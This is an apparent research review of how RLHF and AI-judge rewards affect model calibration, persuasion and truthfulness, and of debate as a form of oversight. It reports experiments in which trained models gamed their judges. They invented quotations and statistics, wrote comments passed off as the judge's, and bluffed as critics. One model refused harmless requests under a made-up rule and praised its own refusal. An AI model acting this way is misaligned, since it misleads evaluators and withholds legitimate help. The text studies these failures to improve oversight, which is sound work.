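Before RLHF, a language model learns by predicting text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, and training on it can produce well-calibrated probabilities. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the base model's token probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions. After post-training, which included RLHF, the error was 0.074.

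This loss of calibration can happen even if the judge doesn't favour confidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B, and the drift penalty β is again 0.2, training multiplies the odds of A by e. The probability of A rises to 80%, but A is still right only 60% of the time. The model now chooses A more consistently, and its token probabilities no longer measure how likely A is to be true.

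A model's stated confidence can then be the better guide. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) studied several models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that their stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the error. Stated confidence can still be poorly calibrated, as the results for Llama3-8B show, but a rise in token-probability error doesn't prove that a model has started to overclaim to its users.

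*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) summarises a more recent account by Xie and colleagues (2026). In that account, models fine-tuned by maximum likelihood (imitating example answers) tend towards calibrated confidence, while methods that optimise a reward, including PPO and GRPO, lead to overconfidence because models exploit the reward. This fits the GPT-4 result but can't fully explain stated confidence. Llama3-8B, after fine-tuning only on examples, claimed 98% confidence in mathematics answers that were right 12% of the time.

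The contrast also doesn't separate the effect of human approval from that of other rewards. Right-or-wrong grading encourages bluffing even without a human judge, and Bereket and Leskovec's models became overconfident when real outcomes determined the reward.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model gained a point for agreeing, lost one for contradicting, and received up to half a point extra for words that express certainty. This is an extreme approval reward, so it should have been more likely than most to ruin calibration.

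On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after this training. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse mentioned in the paper's title. A version fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions had an error of 0.099.

The null result has several possible explanations. The training was short, and before it began Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also rewarded confident words but measured token probabilities, so the model may have become more assertive without the test detecting it. The confidence intervals also allow for an increase of a few percentage points.

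### Current models differ widely

If post-training always made models overconfident, current chat models should all err in the same direction. In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match three short essays on happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. Random guessing would match each essay correctly a third of the time.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
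| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points and DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65. The study used only three essays, deliberately chosen to mislead (the teenager's is the most formal), so it can't show how well calibrated these models are in general. It also didn't compare versions of a model before and after training. But it shows that a chat model can be badly underconfident on a task where others are badly overconfident.

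### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A model can also mislead a judge without expressing more confidence, by giving more convincing reasons to believe something false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

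In the programming task, the model wrote code to solve problems. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They did this because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code.

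RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy on either task, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
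| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the code written after RLHF.

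Evaluators' comments suggest why they were fooled. After RLHF, the reading model made fewer arguments that contradicted themselves, and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one example, it introduced the same wrong answer with "I think" both before and after training. The trained model's answer added made-up quotations containing economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The code became harder to read, but incorrect programs now often passed all the tests evaluators wrote.

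To test whether the approval reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the same method but rewarded them only for correct answers. These models became more accurate, their approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose much less than under the approval reward. On the reading task, evaluators often found these models' explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

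For the reading task, this is strong evidence that rewarding apparent correctness makes false answers more persuasive. The programming result shows something slightly different, because passing two easy tests exploits a weak check on the outcome, and the reward didn't depend on a judge's impression.

The reading experiment may also have been an unusually favourable setting for persuasion. The paper lists the question, the possible answers and the model's argument as training inputs, but not the passage. If the passage was missing, the reward could depend only loosely on the passage's content, so better-looking arguments were the easiest way to score higher. The models were also small by current standards, and three minutes is not long to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

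Wen and colleagues measured the evaluators' confidence, not the model's. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so their percentages aren't true probabilities. But the shift suggests that rewarding a model for human approval can make evaluators overconfident even if the model's wording stays modest.

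### Selecting replies for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

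To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N selection with persuasion as the only goal, so accuracy could affect a reply's score only by making the reply more or less persuasive.

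Selection raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained an average of 0.6 points, with no gain in one of the two experiments. Their replies may have been too similar to one another for selection to make much difference. Fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

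The persuasive replies contained more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Using the reward model to select replies also added about one claim per conversation for the Llama models.

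The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Participants had little chance to notice, since the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Even if accuracy stayed the same, a conversation with 25 claims would contain two and a half times as many false ones as a conversation with ten.

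The experiment isolates the effect of choosing replies for their persuasiveness, because the same models talked to people with and without that selection. It is less clear why the facts-and-evidence instruction reduced accuracy, since a model told to supply many facts may run out of true ones. All the models had instructions to persuade, with or without selection, so the results may not apply when someone asks an assistant for neutral information.

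Inaccuracy and overconfidence are different errors. In the growth example, a model that invents a 30% fall in house sales has made a false claim, even if it concludes only that the economy "may" stall. A model that cites accurate sales figures but concludes that the economy will "certainly" stall is overconfident. The errors are related because a model becomes more overconfident if fewer of its claims are true but it states them just as firmly. The reported accuracy results measure only whether claims were true, so they can't show whether the models also became firmer or more cautious.

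In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with elite debaters, including four world champions, and shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. In a second study, the researchers limited an AI's replies to human length and speed, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. A short reply can be as assertive as a long one, so a confident tone was probably not the main source of the advantage.

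## In a debate, does the judge side with truth or with confidence?

Judges usually find the truth more often after a debate than after hearing a lone advocate. The gain is most reliable when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge hasn't seen. The effect of confidence is less clear, because none of the main experiments made one debater sound surer while keeping the evidence the same. The experiments also used models that the researchers hadn't trained to win debates, so they can't show what models would learn from such training.

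### Why an opponent should deter overclaiming

Irving and colleagues claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The same should be true of overclaiming, because the opponent needs to find only one hole in the argument. If a debater says that the economy will certainly stall, his opponent only has to show that his argument doesn't justify "certainly", not that the economy will grow.

Debate discourages overconfident claims only if the opponent spots the weakness and the judge accepts the criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debater wins 50% of the time if he states his case accurately. If he overstates it, he wins 30% of the time when the judge accepts a criticism of the overstatement and 65% of the time otherwise. If the opponent spots 80% of overstatements, the judge must accept valid criticism more than about 54% of the time to make overstating a losing strategy.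 A judge who accepted every criticism would be no better, because opponents could defeat accurate statements just as easily.

After his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael took a question about whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate judges. He replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. He added that judges could refuse to believe debaters who break agreed rules of good faith.

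### Early debates over hidden texts

The early experiments gave debaters evidence that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after hearing a human consultant.

Judges chose the right answer 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with AI consultants, which is not a detectable difference. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of the text they quoted had already been quoted. The AI consultants were also bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer than it was with people.

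Judges were overconfident even after human debates. When they were at least 95% sure of a verdict, they were right 88% of the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Obscuring evidence is a different problem from using a bold tone, and an opponent who has read the same story can solve it by quoting what the consultant left out.

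In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, without using the right answers in the selection.

More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. But as Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in these experiments believed consultants about 90% of the time. If half the consultants defend wrong answers, a judge that believes 90% of them regardless of what they argue is right only half the time. In a debate, the same judge can't believe both sides, so its gullibility lowers its accuracy less. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from the use of an unusually gullible judge.

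Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task when consultants had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The judge alone is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy, because a consultant who defends a wrong answer half the time can leave the judge worse off than no help at all.

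Genuine quotations let the judge partly check claims against what happened in the story, because a debater who overstates what a character did can be refuted with a single line. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the reading experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of that advantage therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from testing arguments.

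### When people already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants said whether a factual claim was true and how sure they were. They then questioned either one AI advisor or two opposing ones over three rounds, and answered again. The advisors were versions of GPT-4o that could cite sources. A lone advisor argued for the wrong answer about half the time, under instructions to put winning above honesty.

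A lone advisor was about as persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one. Combined, the paper's figures show that advisors who argued for the right answer raised people's accuracy from 62% to 84%, while those who argued for the wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. When people heard both sides, the right answer had an advantage. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, though about 30% of their verdicts were still wrong.

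After all the COVID-19 sessions, people were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate claims and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

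Debate also improved people's calibration on the COVID-19 claims. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered at random and always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. Both groups remained overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

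Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models identify the advisors' persuasion strategies. Debaters cited conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% or 8%. Conflicting evidence can expose a false claim, but these debaters seem to have rarely attacked the step from the evidence to the conclusion, which is usually necessary to show that a true claim has been stated too firmly.

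The researchers repeated the experiment with AI judges, which matter more for training because they can give millions of verdicts. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. When it was told to judge as a particular participant would, with that person's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Whether the judge checks the criticism

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems where the judge could see all the information. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic agreed or objected and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Because the proposer chose its own answer and the critic chose whether to object, neither had to argue against its own assessment.

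The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
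|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the exact sizes of the gains are not very reliable. In the three successful pairs, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones, so debate did more than make them stricter. Strictness alone could have raised the macro-F1 score, which is low for a judge who approves nearly everything.

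In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no more accurate than the judge alone, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through the program with that input, but the weaker judges more often treated the objection as testimony and summarised it. A confident tone would probably matter most to a judge like this, which has little to go on except how the two sides sound, but the researchers didn't measure tone.

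Some arguments are persuasive but too hard for the judge to check. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to reduce this problem.

Even the successful judges owed their performance mostly to the critic's skill, since their final scores were within three points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help the way a critic did, so the benefit came from independent criticism and not just from more text.

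These results don't support the idea that repeated questioning exposes overclaims, because the first criticism produced the entire effect. But the critic was free to agree and wasn't rewarded for winning, so this was closer to a second opinion than to the contest Irving and colleagues had in mind. Five pairs are also too few to separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability.

### Which side debaters choose

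Debates with assigned sides can show whether judges recognise the right answer, but not whether a debater would choose a contrarian claim. The wrong answer also isn't always the unusual one. For example, most people may already believe a false claim about COVID-19 and be surprised by the true one.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which models chose which answer to argue for. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate, where a second model argued the other side, than in consultancy, where one model argued alone. An opponent therefore helped even when the first model hadn't been assigned a wrong answer. This result is about wrong claims, so it doesn't show whether the models preferred surprising ones.

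Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied which side models choose to defend on questions without an agreed answer, mainly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their own views several times, in different wordings, and kept 145 questions on which every model was consistent. Each model then read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, and chose a side to defend.

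When given a description of the judge, the models often switched from their own view to the side that the judge would presumably favour. Without a description, they rarely switched. The prospect of an opponent didn't reliably keep the models to their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they had an opponent, but o3 and GPT-4o switched more often.

Moving towards the judge's opinion can itself be contrarian, depending on the judge. One judge was described as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice, so agreeing with him would mean departing from what most people think. The models also could not stand out by choosing an unusual answer, because each question offered only two sides and the opponent automatically got the other one.

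The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the judge favored views it already held. It picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, regardless of which models were arguing, so its own opinion probably decided many of them. If chat models tend to share moral opinions, a debater who defends its own view is often defending the judge's view too.

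Speaking second also gave debaters an advantage that had nothing to do with the truth. In debates where the second speaker could reply to the first within each round, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six match-ups between models.

In a separate test, GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for both sides of a question, without knowing which side the model believed. GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments for the side the model disbelieved, and rated them clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Rewarding a model for the quality of its arguments might therefore have different effects from rewarding it for winning.

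### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured how confident the debaters were of winning. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances of winning always average 50%, and researchers can detect overconfidence without knowing who won. The models' estimates of their own chances averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, about 23 points too high, and 83.3% after the closing speeches, about 33 points too high.

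By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Each model gave its estimate before seeing its opponent's latest speech, so the two had different information and could both have had good reason to expect to win. But over many debates, well-calibrated estimates would still average 50%, and hearing the other side's arguments shouldn't raise that average.

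The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, which rules out the excuse that a strong model expected a weak opponent.

| Debaters | Average confidence after opening | Average confidence after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
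| Copies, with each side's estimate visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Models told that their opponent would see their estimate of winning were no more confident than the others, so the high estimates don't seem to be an attempt to intimidate. Even models that started at exactly 50% became more confident as they debated. College debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances, at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

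Prasad and Nguyen limited the rise in models' confidence by asking them to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might. Average confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, though the models still began far too confident.

These figures measure how strongly the debaters expected to win, not how strongly they believed their claims. A lawyer, for example, can expect to win a case that she privately thinks is weak. Debate training can't explain the overconfidence, because the researchers used existing models and didn't reward them for winning. Ordinary post-training may have contributed, but the researchers didn't compare models before and after it.

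Prasad and Nguyen's experiment can't show whether confidence helped a debater win, because the verdicts were too unreliable. The six AI judges who decided the winners often disagreed, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. They also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time.

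## What models learn from training against an AI judge

The debaters in those experiments were not rewarded for winning. When a model is rewarded based on a judge's verdict, it can learn what the judge accepts, and without an opponent it often learns to get wrong answers accepted. An opponent slows this down considerably, but the opponent is also rewarded for winning and learns to overstate its objections.

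### Training without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, but the model was still right only about 20% of the time.

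There is a limit to how large this gap can get. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge then accepts a·t + (1 − a)·f of all answers. Subtracting the true accuracy, a, leaves a gap of

(1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

Since f is at most 1 and the second term only reduces the total, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. This limit is arithmetic and holds for any judge, so the finding is how close training came to it.

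| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written reasoning, 4B | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Mathematics without written reasoning, 8B | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Mathematics with written reasoning, 4B | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Common misconceptions, 4B | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

In the first row, the judge was already badly wrong before training, with a gap of about 51 points. Accuracy was low partly because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason, it gave few wrong answers to exploit, so the danger is greatest on tasks that a model can barely do.

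The gap means that the judge is overconfident. The model's own calibration is unknown because it gave answers without stating probabilities.

A control run supports the view that the judge's approval caused the change. It used the same training method but rewarded matching the correct answer, and accuracy rose by 3 points while the gap stayed almost the same. Judges that had played no part in training also accepted many of the judge-trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou required three models from different developers to approve an answer, they still unanimously accepted at least 55% of the wrong ones. These answers were unemphatic and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, and were shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training.

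Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. The judge could solve most of these problems, but seeing a finished solution seems to have swayed its own working. Having the judge answer first works only if it can do the task and the answer is simple enough to match exactly. On programming problems, this method made the weakest judge slightly worse.

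Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) ran a similar experiment with GRPO and separate judges that stayed fixed during training. The table shows the results for a solver with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
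| 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | No judge | 61% → 65% |

A better judge limited the damage, but training against even the best one did not detectably improve the solver's mathematics. An even smaller solver did not detectably improve when trained with correct answers either, so the judge doesn't explain its lack of progress.

In one wrong answer that the 7B judge accepted, the solver correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The solution states this total without boasting, in the same flat tone it would use for a correct one.

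Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. In Wang's data, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones seems to matter more than its lead over the solver. The 0.5B solver fooled a 3B judge sooner than the 1.5B solver fooled a 7B judge, although the 3B judge had the bigger lead. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one pairing had a judge smaller than the solver.

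### Judges that reason before they score

An obvious remedy is to have the judge reason before it scores an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges reasoned first, and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained models against the small judges and had the large model score the trained models' answers.

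When judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models earned almost the top score from their own judge, but the large model's scores for them collapsed. Using larger judges of this kind only delayed the collapse. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores also kept rising, so the training appeared to succeed.

But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of these models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. It fooled the large judge even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a widely used benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing tasks.

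This is a crude form of overclaiming, since the model assured the judge that a useless answer was a good one. It is also the clearest case of a judge rewarding a model for praising its own answer. But the model also used other tricks, so it is unclear how much the self-praise contributed.

Checking for reward hacking with a stronger model can fail, because the stronger model may share the weaker judge's blind spot, as it did here. Agreement with the large model on ordinary answers also didn't predict whether a judge would work in training. A 14B judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with the large model slightly more often than a 4B reasoning judge did, yet the models trained against the 14B judge collapsed.

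### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, where they could check its answers against correct ones. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, and the model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers chose this setup because they expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next.

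In the runs without an opponent, the judge voted on the model's solution alone. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Both could reason privately before writing. In another run, a program rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

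| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% | Falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last, although that is only 2.1 percentage points. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

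The decline after the peak matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell from the reward that accuracy has begun to fall. In the runs without an opponent, the judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth, while the correlation lasted much longer in the runs with a critic.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the solver trained more slowly in debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could by itself postpone a decline, so it may explain some of debate's stability.

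### Why accuracy falls after its peak

The formula for the judge's acceptance rate shows that reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver gets 73% of math problems right and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.74. Now suppose the solver adopts an authoritative style that gets 70% of its wrong answers accepted, but its accuracy drops to 68%. Its average reward rises to 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.84.

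If a critic keeps the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers at 30%, the same change lowers the reward to 0.71, and training moves away from it. The critic can help even if the judge still makes mistakes, as long as it makes persuasion earn less reward than correct mathematics.

The researchers say they lack a detailed explanation of these dynamics, but the transcripts fit this account. Without a critic, the solver came to rely on authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. It also wrote comments that it presented as the judge's or the critic's. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts late in training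 and occasionally called the problem flawed, but the more blatant tricks didn't appear.

Persuasive habits also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. A model rewarded for correct answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few training questions that let a model exploit the judge's errors could affect its answers to many others.

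The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, hoping it would spot a wrong solution more easily next to a correct one. Reward hacking set in faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

This makes sense if the two solutions in most pairs are both right or both wrong. If each solution is independently right 73% of the time, both are right in 53% of pairs and both are wrong in 7%. In the remaining 40%, the judge can pick the right one, but in the other 60% it must still pick a winner and can only go by style, length or clarity. Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the share of pairs with no difference in correctness is probably higher than 60%. A judge that votes on single solutions can accept both or reject both. The experiment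 was preliminary, but Liu and colleagues also found that training against pairwise judges led to reward hacking or to answers that deceived the judge.

### What the critic learned

Debate training improved the solver's behaviour but worsened the critic's. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections were useful, such as pointing out a step the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe a critic that wrote in capitals and told the judge that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

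About three quarters of the solutions were right by then, so a critic that called them all wrong would be correct about a quarter of the time, however certain it sounded. Not every objection said the solution was wrong, but the reward gave the critic no reason to avoid saying so.

After training, critics told to confirm correct solutions behaved the same way as critics told to make the strongest case against the solver.

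The critic became even bolder when the judge was weaker. The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge, but the solver also began using capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

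The same model learned to argue soberly in its first answer and to bluster in later turns. Much of this contrast is probably because a critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while a solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

Kenton and colleagues partly accept a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to an attorney who defends clients whether or not they are guilty. But the solver and critic share the same weights, and the experiment doesn't establish whether bluster learned as the critic could spread to other tasks.

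A dishonest critic can also ruin the solver's training. In early runs with no limit on the critic's length, it wrote longer and longer objections, won on almost all problems, and accuracy collapsed. Later runs therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The critic's main problem was convincing the judge. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

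Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, spurious criticism. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and the model could already solve most of them, which may be why they limited how much it could reason.

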